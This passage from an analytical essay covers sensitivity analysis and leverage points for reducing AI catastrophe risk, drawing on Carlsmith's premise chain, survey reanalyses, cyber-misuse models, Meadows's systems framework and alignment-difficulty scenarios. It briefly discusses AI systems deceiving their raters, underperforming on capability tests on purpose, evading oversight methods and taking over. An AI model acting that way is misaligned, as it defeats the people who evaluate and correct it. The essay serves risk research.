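| This grows until humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 0.13 points | 12.8% |
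| Losing power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.05 points | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's six premises work like a fault tree in which all six events must happen. Total risk is proportional to each premise's probability, so every premise has an elasticity of 1. Every premise also has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 100%, because making any of them false would remove the whole risk, so neither measure can rank the premises. The derivative of total risk with respect to each premise's probability is largest for alignment difficulty and loss of power, but only because Carlsmith gave them the lowest probabilities.

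Sobol indices for a chain like this depend on how uncertain each estimate is relative to its size. If $c_i$ is the standard deviation of input $i$ divided by its mean, and the inputs are independent, then

$$S_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\prod_j (1+c_j^2) - 1}$$

The last premise would explain very little of the variance if everyone gave it a probability near 95%, while a premise that some people put at 5% and others at 90% would explain a great deal.

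### Froolow's reanalysis

A health economist who writes as Froolow examined this kind of uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund. He assumed that AGI would be invented and added a step to exclude its deliberate use for harm. He asked people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as experts. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

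Froolow borrowed his method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, he picked one respondent's answer at random. He then multiplied the answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in roughly half of the simulated worlds, a figure the Future Fund had given as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. The risk was 50% or more in about 5% of them.

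The figure is low because the steps are multiplied together. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged. A single low answer can greatly reduce the product, and a high answer can't offset it because no answer can exceed 100%.

However, the probability of catastrophe that these answers imply is the average risk across draws, not 1.6%. Suppose a chain has two steps, and half of the respondents put each step at 90% while the other half put it at 10%. Drawing an answer for each step independently gives a risk of 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 1% a quarter of the time. The geometric mean of these risks is 9%, but their average is 25%, which is also the product of the average answers for the two steps. In general, the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages, so this kind of uncertainty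 can't lower Froolow's average much below 18.7%. A planner deciding how to reduce the chance of catastrophe should use the average, for the same reason that maximising log-odds is a poor goal.

The answers may also be correlated. In the two-step example, if the same people give the high answer to both questions, the risk is 81% or 1% with equal probability, and the average rises to 41%. Froolow's method separates each person's answers, which removes any correlation between them. He acknowledges that correlated inputs are a serious weakness.

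Froolow then compared the answers in low-risk worlds (risk below 3%) with those in high-risk worlds (risk above 35%). An input separates the two groups well if its values differ a lot between them. The essay exists in two versions that use the same survey, but their summaries disagree about which input is the best separator. In one, Froolow names the chance that alignment turns out to be easy, and in the other, the chance that humanity could stop an AI system that had already gained substantial resources. His discussion of the results favours the second input in both versions. He judged the separation from graphs, which he warns are very easy to misread. He could have reduced the confusion by calculating an index for each input.

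Even a precise sensitivity index would depend on the question. Suppose input A is 1% with a probability of one in ten and 50% otherwise, and input B is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the risk is their product, B alone explains about 71% of the variance in risk and A alone about 21%. On a logarithmic scale, A explains 74% and B 26%, because A's rare low value divides the risk by 50. A is therefore better for identifying extremely low-risk worlds, while B has more influence on the level of risk in ordinary ones. The input that best identifies low-risk worlds can have little effect on the average risk.

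Survey respondents on average gave a 57% chance that an AI system with dangerous resources would go on to disempower humanity, while the self-described experts gave 76%. Changing only this containment estimate to the experts' figure raises the whole group's overall risk estimate from 18.7% to 24.9%. The experts' own overall estimate is 29.6%, so containment accounts for a little over half of the gap between the two groups. Much of the rest comes from the experts' higher probability that nobody would deliberately set AI a catastrophic task. Froolow, by contrast, attributes almost all of the gap to containment.

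The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project later rebuilt Carlsmith's chain in Analytica, a program for drawing and running models. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The project also tested the effect of uncertainty in Carlsmith's six original probabilities by giving them all the same spread in log-odds and gradually widening it. At the widest spread plotted, the median risk had fallen from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean had hardly changed. The apparent fall in risk came from using the median. If the chain had listed events that must all happen for humanity to survive, the same uncertainty would have lowered the median chance of survival.

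Participants at a workshop on the Analytica model disagreed more about what some numbers meant than about their values. For instance, the premise that alignment is hard leaves open whether some developers might still build aligned systems and use them for defence. Several participants wanted to split it into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. Different interventions would affect these two quantities, so a planner couldn't use a sensitivity index for the combined premise to decide which one to work on.

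### Structure as an input

An analyst who varies every probability in a chain still assumes that the chain's structure is correct. Critics argue that structural choices can matter more than all the parameters together, and Froolow tested one such choice in a follow-up.

His basic chain gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He then turned it into a race in which AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment and unrelated disasters could happen in any order. To isolate the effect of this structure, he fixed the probability of each step at its average and let only the dates vary. The risk fell to 6.7%. Part of that 3.1-point drop came from other disasters happening first, such as nuclear war or lasting totalitarian rule, so the chance of a good outcome rose by less.

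The dates mattered because the estimates for catastrophe and alignment were close together. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one occurred, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, alignment would always be solved too late, so finishing the research a year sooner would have no effect. However, about 20% of the responses put alignment before catastrophe. When Froolow sampled from all the dates, the order varied between simulations, so solving alignment earlier could prevent some catastrophes.

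The new structure therefore lets a planner compare different dates for the invention of AI, which the original chain leaves out. In Froolow's model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, and each year of delay raised the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, though Froolow had little confidence in the second figure. The model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all danger, and it makes progress depend on time, although money or expertise might limit it instead.

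The structure of a risk model can affect its estimate more than any single probability in it. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six events. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued instead that catastrophe is the default and survival requires several successes. Suppose there are six events, each with a probability of 60%. The risk is 4.7% if catastrophe requires all six, and 95.3% if survival does. In the first case, raising one of the probabilities to 100% increases the risk only to 7.8%.

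The advice also differs between the two pictures. In the first, making one event impossible eliminates the risk. In the second, making one success certain raises the chance of survival only from 4.7% to 7.8%, so a planner has to work on all six. The pictures differ in the same way as layers and separate risks, but here nobody knows which one the world resembles.

Analysts can include this doubt about structure in a global sensitivity analysis by treating the choice of structure as another input. If the two structures get equal weight and each probability varies independently and uniformly between 40% and 80%, the choice of structure explains 99.7% of the variance in risk. Refining the probabilities would then be of little use without better evidence about the structure. However, this result depends on the equal weights and on using two extreme structures. A real model could mix them, with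 several dangerous systems each offering a route to catastrophe and every route requiring several events.

Smaller changes to a model's structure can have smaller effects. Froolow merged some of Carlsmith's steps to leave four, since people might see disempowerment and existential catastrophe as much the same thing. Fewer worlds then had very low risks, because there were fewer chances to draw a low probability, but the geometric mean hardly changed. A sensitivity analysis should report which conclusions hold under this kind of change, since listing a wide range for each parameter can't show that.

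### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed recent models cover a narrower danger. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for estimating the harm that AI adds to a particular kind of attack. For a cyberattack, the expected harm in a year is

$$H = N \times a \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a success. $P$ depends on a series of steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious software. When every step is necessary, their conditional probabilities multiply. When either of two routes would do, the chance that at least one works is

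$$p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2$$

if they are independent.

The modellers first use past incidents and other data to estimate what each quantity would be without AI, and an expert reviews the figures. Experts then estimate what most of the quantities would be if attackers had AI systems that can complete certain test tasks. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from the estimated ranges, taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. This preserves the connections between each expert's answers, which Froolow's sampling destroyed.

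Murray and colleagues suggest using the results to find bottlenecks for attackers and to see which uncertain inputs contribute most to high estimates of harm. In the formulas, halving the success rate of a necessary step halves the harm, but halving the success rate of one of several alternative steps reduces it by less. For example, suppose an attacker can enter a network through a fake email, with a 40% chance of success, or through a software flaw, with a 30% chance. The chance of entry is 58%, and halving the success rate of the emails lowers it only to 44%. A measure against emails alone would lower it even less if attackers responded by putting more effort into software flaws.

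*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack. Human experts supplied estimates for one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and a language model simulating five experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models. AI seemed to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing damage once inside, although the amount of help varied widely within each.

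These findings suggest where defenders might look first, but they don't yet support a ranking of defences. For the ransomware model, human experts sometimes estimated a total increase in harm more than ten times as large as the language model did. The two sources agreed fairly well on probabilities, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The formula multiplies three such quantities, so if all three estimates were 70% lower, the estimated harm would be 37 times smaller. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

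Dividing a stage into smaller steps makes it easier to connect to particular defences and tests, but wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. As Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology paper, an expert who estimates a whole stage can allow for routes that nobody has listed, while experts who estimate its parts may each imagine a different attack. The product of their estimates may then not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

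### Inputs to study and inputs to change

An input that explains much of the variance in risk is worth studying. It is worth acting on only if someone can change it. For a small change, the effect of an intervention is roughly

$$\Delta R \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i$$

where $\Delta x_i$ is how far the intervention moves each input. For a large change, the planner should run the model again with the new values. Sensitivity indices contain no information about $\Delta x_i$, or about what it would cost.

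Suppose the risk is the chance that AI reaches a dangerous level, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, multiplied by the chance that defences fail, which is between 38% and 42%. The average risk is 20%. The first factor explains more than 99% of the variance, but suppose no available policy can affect it. A programme that halves the chance that defences fail would cut the average risk to 10%, even though that factor explains almost none of the variance. Research on how likely AI is to reach a dangerous level would help only if the answer might change what the planner does.

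In the cyber models, the experts saved effort by not estimating how much AI would improve steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. If a step succeeds 90% of the time without AI, AI can raise its success rate by at most a ninth, so leaving out that improvement has a limited effect on the estimated increase in harm. But a defence that cut the success rate to 45% would halve the harm. A defender who looked only for the steps where AI helps most, or where experts disagree most, could overlook this step.

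Some inputs indicate danger without causing it. The cyber models use scores on tests of AI capability, so a developer could lower the modelled risk by training a system to do badly on those tests, even if it remained just as useful to attackers. In Froolow's model, one of the inputs that best separates low-risk and high-risk worlds is the chance that nobody deliberately sets AI a catastrophic task. Making deliberate misuse more likely lowers the modelled risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, because people are more likely to have already caused a different catastrophe.

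An intervention may also change several inputs at once. The cyber models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although Murray and colleagues point out that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. If a defence halves the chance of success and a third of the attackers then give up, the harm falls by two-thirds. Changing only the success rate would show the harm falling by half, which would undervalue the defence compared with interventions such as better backups, which reduce only the damage.

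When a planner is choosing between two interventions, the most useful quantity to analyse is the difference between their effects. The planner runs both in the same simulated world, records which does better, and repeats this across the plausible inputs and model structures. For example, suppose measure A removes 30% of the risk, measure B removes 5 percentage points, and the baseline risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5% and 50%. A removes 8.25 points on average and beats B in the 74% of simulated worlds where the baseline is above about 17%. If the alternative to A is instead a measure that costs the same and removes 20% of the risk, the baseline accounts for all the variation in how much risk each measure removes, but A is better in every world, so a more accurate estimate of the baseline couldn't change the choice.

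## Leverage points

Systems analysts call the best places to act in a complex system, such as a company, a city or an ecosystem, "leverage points". The environmental scientist Donella Meadows describes them as places where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes everywhere. She ranked twelve kinds in a 1999 essay on the subject.

### Meadows's twelve places to intervene

The list uses terms from systems analysis. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away, like water in a bath. A balancing feedback loop corrects deviations, as a thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop amplifies them, as compound interest does. The table orders the leverage points from weakest to strongest and gives an AI example for each.

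| Place | What to change | Illustration from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers such as taxes and standards | The fine for releasing an untested model |
| 11 | The size of buffers | Spare staff for emergencies |
| 10 | The physical layout of stocks and flows | Where the data centres are |
| 9 | The length of delays | The time between an incident and a report |
| 8 | The strength of balancing loops | How reliably operators can shut a system down |
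| 7 | The strength of reinforcing loops | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| 6 | Who has which information | Who sees the results of safety tests |
| 5 | Rules | Who pays for the damage |
| 4 | The power to change the system's structure | Whether a regulator can set up new bodies |
| 3 | Goals | Whether a company aims above all to be first |
| 2 | The paradigm, or shared beliefs, behind the goals | The belief that AI development is a race |
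| 1 | The power to step outside any paradigm | Willingness to give up such beliefs |

Meadows ranks numbers last because changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. A higher fine leaves the same companies with the same goals and information. Physical layout matters more, but rebuilding is slow and expensive, so the best time to act is during the initial design. She ranks slowing a reinforcing loop above strengthening a balancing one because slower growth gives the balancing loops more time to work.

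Information can change behaviour without any rebuilding. In a story Meadows retells about identical houses, households with the electricity meter in the front hall used about 30% less electricity than those with it in the basement. Meadows ranks rules above information because they limit what anyone may do, and goals higher still because people adjust the rest of the system to serve them.

She also passes on a warning from Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics. He found that people in a company often knew where the leverage point was but were pushing it hard in the wrong direction. In his computer model of a city, subsidised low-income housing was a leverage point, but the city, including its poorer residents, did better with less of it. Government policy at the time was to build more. Forrester's conclusion about housing depends on the model's assumptions.

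Meadows based the order of her list of leverage points on experience rather than measurement. She wrote the first version during a meeting about world trade, called it tentative and said every item has exceptions. She also thought systems resist change more strongly at points higher on the list. An intervention at one of those points could therefore have an enormous effect if it worked and still be a poor use of money.

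### Leverage as effect per unit of cost

A planner can check a claim about leverage by splitting it into two factors. If $R$ is the risk, $x_i$ an input and $C$ the money spent on changing it, then

$$\text{leverage of } i = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta x_i} \times \frac{\Delta x_i}{\Delta C}$$

The first factor is the sensitivity of the risk to the input. The second is how far a unit of money moves the input.

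Suppose a catastrophe happens if an AI system develops dangerous goals (10%), monitoring misses them (50%) and the emergency response fails to contain the system (40%). The baseline risk is then 2%. These probabilities and the costs below are invented.

| Input | Risk removed by lowering it one point | How far $10 million lowers it | Risk removed by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals | 0.20 points | 0.2 points | 0.04 points |
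| Monitoring fails | 0.04 points | 5 points | 0.20 points |
| Response fails | 0.05 points | 2 points | 0.10 points |

Risk is most sensitive to dangerous goals and least sensitive to monitoring, but monitoring is the best lever because it is much cheaper to improve. Research on preventing dangerous goals would have to become five times cheaper to match it. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) names transparent data practices, diverse stakeholder engagement and routine audits as leverage points for AI governance. To rank those three, a planner would need to know how sensitive risk is to each and how much each costs to improve.

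Forrester's warning concerns the sign of the first factor. Someone who has the sign wrong does the most damage where leverage is greatest.

The first factor should also include how other people react. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that interventions cause compensating adjustments elsewhere, such as companies finding ways around a regulation. If better monitoring made developers complacent about emergencies, so that the response failed 43% of the time instead of 40%, the $10 million spent on monitoring would remove only 0.065 points, and improving the response would become the best lever.

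Conservation biologists have applied the same reasoning to real animals. Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) studied the Helmeted Honeyeater, an endangered Australian bird, in *Accounting for management costs in sensitivity analyses of matrix population models*. Once they included costs, protecting nests was a better choice than improving the birds' survival, which a standard sensitivity analysis favoured. A more detailed simulation confirmed this result. For koalas, the best plan was to manage both survival and reproduction, although the standard analysis again favoured survival alone. Salomon, McCarthy and colleagues later examined uncertainty in the costs in *Incorporating Uncertainty of Management Costs in Sensitivity Analyses of Matrix Population Models*.

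### How elasticity rankings fail

Even setting costs aside, a ranking by sensitivity can fail if some inputs have much more room to change than others. Conservation biology offers an unusually direct test of this. Biologists use matrix models to project how many animals of each age or stage will be alive next year. The models give a growth rate $\lambda$, and a population shrinks when $\lambda$ is below 1. Wisdom and Mills explain in *Sensitivity analysis to guide population recovery* that recovery plans often target the survival or birth rate with the highest elasticity.

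Mills, Doak and Wisdom (1999), in *Reliability of Conservation Actions Based on Elasticity Analysis of Matrix Models*, checked whether such targets hold up when the rates vary as much as they do in nature. They began with a hypothetical species described by

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_j(1-1/T) & F \\ s_j/T & s_a \end{pmatrix}$$

where $s_j$ and $s_a$ are the yearly survival of juveniles and adults, $T$ is the average number of years spent as a juvenile, and $F$ is the number of one-year-olds that each adult produces. At the average values, $\lambda$ is 0.81, so the population is collapsing. Putting the best natural value of each rate into the matrix, one at a time, gives the last column of the table.

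| Rate | Average | Elasticity | Best natural value | Growth rate at that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult survival | 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Juvenile survival | 0.3 | 0.359 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| One-year-olds per adult | 4 | 0.245 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Years as a juvenile | 7 | −0.226 | 3.5 | 0.96 |

Shortening the juvenile period offers the largest gain, despite having the weakest elasticity, because the period can be halved. Juvenile survival can rise by only a sixth, so it offers the smallest gain even though its elasticity is the second highest. The elasticities also depend on the starting point. When the juvenile period drops below about 5.5 years, juvenile survival has a higher elasticity than adult survival and ranks first.

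Elasticities can predict the wrong direction when two rates change together. If juvenile survival rises to its best value while the number of young falls to its natural minimum of 2, the elasticities sum to $0.359 - 0.245$, which suggests that growth will improve, but growth drops from 0.81 to 0.73.

Mills and his co-authors then used field data on three species. Elasticities worked well for prairie chickens and fairly well for desert tortoises when every rate changed by the same 20%. When pairs of rates moved to their natural extremes instead, the elasticities predicted the wrong direction in 15% of the tortoise cases, and there were similar errors for killer whales. Multiplying each elasticity by the actual change in the rate improved the predictions considerably. Some tortoise predictions still had the wrong sign, because growth responds nonlinearly to large changes and the method is linear.

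The killer whales also show that a rate can have high elasticity but little room for improvement. Their population growth is most sensitive to the survival of breeding adults, which already averages 99.96% a year. This is a strong reason to protect the adults, but managers can hardly raise their survival any further.

The ranking did hold for prairie chickens, whose juvenile survival had both the highest elasticity and the widest natural range. Johan Ehrlén and his co-authors objected that the three species were arbitrary cases and that unequal variation isn't a fault of elasticities. In *Elasticity Analysis for Conservation Decision Making* (2001), Mills, Doak and Wisdom replied that they had picked the species for how complete the data were. They agreed that the mathematics was sound and that equal changes had seldom altered the rankings, but faulted how conservationists used the method.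 A later meta-analysis of plant models, *life history and phylogeny explain the bias in sensitivity analysis*, also found strongly nonlinear responses that make the standard method misleading.

One way to rank interventions with nonlinear effects is a global sensitivity analysis, such as the one developed for conservation in *Life stage simulation analysis* (Wisdom, Mills and Doak, 2000). To use this method for AI, a planner would need to estimate the range over which policies could move each variable, by judging what developers and governments can change.

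### Acting on safety culture

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies systems thinking to AI safety. Engineers used to trace an accident back along a chain of events to a root cause. The paper argues that this method misses feedback loops and accidents with many contributing causes. It therefore opposes requiring every safety project to prevent a specific failure. Projects can also work on diffuse factors, such as safety culture (developers' attitudes and beliefs about safety), the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams and the pressure to compete.

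A diffuse factor can have high leverage if it strengthens several defence layers at once, just as a risk factor can if it weakens several. In the example with dangerous goals, monitoring and response, a better safety culture that lowered each of the three probabilities by a tenth would cut the risk from 2% to about 1.46%, a reduction of 0.54 percentage points. A culture programme would then be more cost-effective than monitoring if it cost less than about $27 million, but the assumed one-tenth reductions are hard to justify.

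Hendrycks and Mazeika rely mostly on the experience of other industries. They quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who calls safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. This estimate supports starting early, but it doesn't show how many accidents that would prevent. Neither source measures how much a change in culture would lower the risk from AI.

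Their advice on choosing projects is close to the formula for leverage. They call a problem important if substantial progress on it would greatly reduce risk, and tractable if extra resources would bring progress. They also consider neglectedness, because an additional researcher achieves less in a crowded field.

They also recommend that researchers measure general capabilities alongside the safety goal, to help notice when safety work is increasing risk. Training a model to follow users' preferences, for example, may make it more capable in general, and greater capability can raise or lower risk. In image recognition, more accurate models tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, but some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy. Test scores are only a proxy for risk, but they give researchers an early check on one side effect, increased general capability.

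### Disruptions that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an AI catastrophe. In the decisive one, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. The paper develops an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040. By then, AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights have damaged trust and institutions. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments, too distrusted or too busy at home to cooperate, drift into war. She recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She would keep central control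 of advanced AI development as a defence against the decisive route.

The scenario is a thought experiment, supported by comparisons with power grids, financial markets and the COVID-19 pandemic. It makes the route easier to imagine but doesn't show how likely that route is or how much risk the monitoring would remove. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and validate them against history and experiments.

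A toy model shows what such work would have to measure. Let $r$ be society's resilience, between 0 and 1, and let disruptions wear it away at a rate $d$:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \rho\, r(1-r) - d$$

Here $\rho$ sets the speed of recovery. Recovery is slow when resilience is low, because few working institutions remain to repair the others. If $d$ is below $\rho/4$, resilience can settle at

$$r^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1-\frac{4d}{\rho}}\right)$$

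When disruptions exceed that limit, resilience always falls to zero. With $\rho = 0.4$ per year, the limit is 0.10 per year. Cutting disruptions from 0.04 to 0.02 per year raises the level at which resilience settles from 89% to 95%. An equal cut from 0.11 to 0.09 lets resilience settle at 66%. Without that cut, it would fall from 100% to zero in about 40 years.

Disruptions also make society more vulnerable to a sudden shock. With disruptions at 0.04 per year, a shock has to destroy about 77 percentage points of resilience to start a collapse. At 0.09, about 32 points are enough, so a planner who studied only the final shock would miss most of the cause.

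### When a humble number decides the outcome

In the toy model, a policy that lowers $d$ by tightening a numerical standard ranks at the bottom of Meadows's list, and one that raises $\rho$ ranks four places higher because it strengthens a balancing loop. But the resting level depends only on the ratio $d/\rho$, so cutting $d$ by a fifth has the same effect on it as raising $\rho$ by a quarter. Between two such changes, the better policy is the one that costs less.

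Meadows wrote that numbers become leverage points when they enter a range that sets off something higher on her list, though she thought such critical numbers were rarer than people suppose. A planner can't tell from her list whether a particular number is near that range. A regulator also has to decide when to act on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) proposes principles for the timing of AI regulation and for the risk thresholds that should trigger it.

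Deep levers, such as a company's goals and beliefs, are hard to measure. A regulator can check whether a company has paid a fine or published its test results, but a company can announce a new goal without changing what it does. Better evidence of a change would be how often the company delays a product for safety reasons, or whether it promotes the people who ask for the delay.

Some changes to information and rules are small enough to test. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that regulators treat AI policies as perturbations of a complex system, explore and test their effects, and revise the policies accordingly. For example, regulators could require incident reports in one sector first and compare it with a sector that has no such requirement. A change in what a whole society believes about AI can't be tested this way because there is no unaffected group for comparison.

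A planner can still calculate what chance of success a deep lever would need to be the better choice. Suppose a $10 million campaign to change developers' goals would cut the 2% risk by 1 percentage point if it succeeded and have no effect if it failed. It would need more than a 20% chance of success to beat spending the same money on monitoring, which removes 0.20 points. If failure instead made developers more secretive and added half a point of risk, the campaign would need about a 47% chance of success.

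## Ranking when the regime is unknown

The best intervention often depends on facts that a planner can't look up, such as whether today's safety methods will keep working on much more capable systems. The planner then needs a list of possible regimes and a rule for choosing between interventions without knowing which regime holds. People who work on AI risk have drawn up two kinds of list, one based on how hard alignment is and the other on how far governments and developers will go to avoid a catastrophe.

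### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

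Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its work would depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment is easy, the company may turn to helping policymakers with the wider effects of AI. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with others. If alignment is close to impossible, it would collect evidence of that and warn others. Anthropic spreads its research over all three scenarios but expects safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate one, which fits the rule that a given shift in log-odds is worth most near even odds.

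*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the same range more finely. Each level is a world in which a particular technique is just enough to align AI that could transform society. The next table splits the levels at the two points where Martin expects the nature of the problem to change.

| Levels | What would be enough | What Martin would emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary instructions (1), training on human ratings (2), or adding ratings from another AI (3) | Misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics |
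| 4–7 | Supervising work that people can't judge unaided (4), with AI research assistants (5) or tools that inspect a model's internal workings (6), or learning from contained experiments on dangerous systems (7) | Alignment research, and policies that give leading projects time to use it |
| 8–10 | Theory worked out in advance (8), a replacement for deep learning (9), or nothing at all (10) | Tests that demonstrate the danger and build support for stopping |

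Martin assumes that above level 3, a system that earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to deceive them, and that above level 7, systems suddenly become able to evade every earlier method. In 2023 he put the methods then used on the most advanced models between levels 2 and 3.

The scale orders the levels but doesn't define the distances between them, so a planner shouldn't average them. A planner who thinks levels 2 and 10 are equally likely would get an average of 6, but the inspection tools that suffice at level 6 are unnecessary at level 2 and can't align anything at level 10.

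A technique can also do harm at levels above the one where it suffices. Martin points out that an inadequate method may hide the problem by making a system look aligned, and may also make the system more useful and so more widely sold. In a comment on his essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth went further and argued that training on human ratings directly rewards deception. He expects prompting alone to be safe in some worlds where training on ratings fails. Martin agreed that training on ratings is worse than prompting if deception arises by default, but thought it is better in easy worlds, where a model without it would fail often and crudely. They therefore disagree about both which technique belongs at which level and which level is real.

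Another commenter, Joseph Bloom, doubted that anyone can place techniques on such a scale before seeing the systems they are meant for. He compared it to someone who doesn't understand biology ranking diseases by how hard they are to cure. Martin accepted that the scale is mainly useful to people in strategy and governance.

### How much political will there might be

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sorts the possibilities by what governments and companies are prepared to do. Its six authors imagine that the United States has to choose a plan in 2029, and they recommend Plan A, a slowdown that the US and China can both verify. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it. Five of the six also gave odds that each plan would actually happen. Hamamoto (2026) reports Lifland's estimates and the range of those odds in *What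 Is AI 2040?*, a business consultant's guide to the scenario.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and open their research to inspection | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation buys some time | 45% | 8–25% |
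| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Developers race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 25% | 25–50% |

The authors also describe a Plan S, in which everyone stops advancing the most capable systems indefinitely.

Different work is useful under each plan. Plan A depends on tracking chips and verifying what data centres are doing, so research on verification is most valuable where governments might agree to it. For Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises advice for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company should stop increasing its systems' general abilities once they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do it. Under Plan D, the safety team can't stop the training of stronger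 models and may have to do this work while capabilities increase beyond that point. A detailed plan for using a six-month pause is therefore valuable under Plan C but nearly worthless under Plan D.

Even under Plan C, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result. The roadmap therefore recommends using AI labour to gain time, for example by building verification tools or demonstrating dangers to governments. This could move the world to Plan A or B.

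A planner can try to change political will, but not how hard alignment is. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk of takeover by 0.47 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, a technical measure that works only under Plan D would have to lower the risk of takeover under that plan by about 1.2 points to achieve the same reduction.

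Lifland says he is far from confident in the exact numbers, and his co-authors would weigh political work quite differently. On somewhat looser definitions of the plans, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Ryan Greenblatt gives 55%. The authors' figures for Plan A are closer together, from 70% to 81%. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A therefore raises the chance of avoiding takeover by at least 0.6 points on Kokotajlo's figures and at most 0.26 points on Greenblatt's.

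The two ways of sorting the possibilities are also connected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) endorses a reader's point that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it and easy enough to solve before the deal collapses. A reply in the comments, citing the project's modelling, puts the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken at about 50%. AI 2040 says that Plan S might be better than Plan A, and that the choice depends on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is.

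### Four rules and one table

Suppose a planner can choose only one of three measures and gives the easy, middle and hard regimes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The effects below are invented and measured in percentage points of risk removed. Slowing development adds half a point of risk in the easy regime, perhaps because useful defences arrive later.

| Measure | Easy | Middle | Hard | Average at 50/30/20 | Average at 60/30/10 | Worst case | Largest regret |
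|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve present methods | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0 | 5 |
| Research on hard cases | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Slow development | −0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.35 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 2 |

An intervention's average effect, or expected value, is the sum of its effects in each regime, each multiplied by that regime's probability. Slowing development ranks first when the probabilities are 50/30/20, but it drops to last if the planner moves ten percentage points from the hard regime to the easy one.

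If the probability of the middle regime stays at 30%, slowing is best when the probability of the hard regime is above 19%. Research on hard cases is best between about 7% and 19%, and improving present methods is best below that. Two planners who put the hard regime at 15% and 25% are close by the standards of this subject, but the first should choose research on hard cases and the second should choose slowing.

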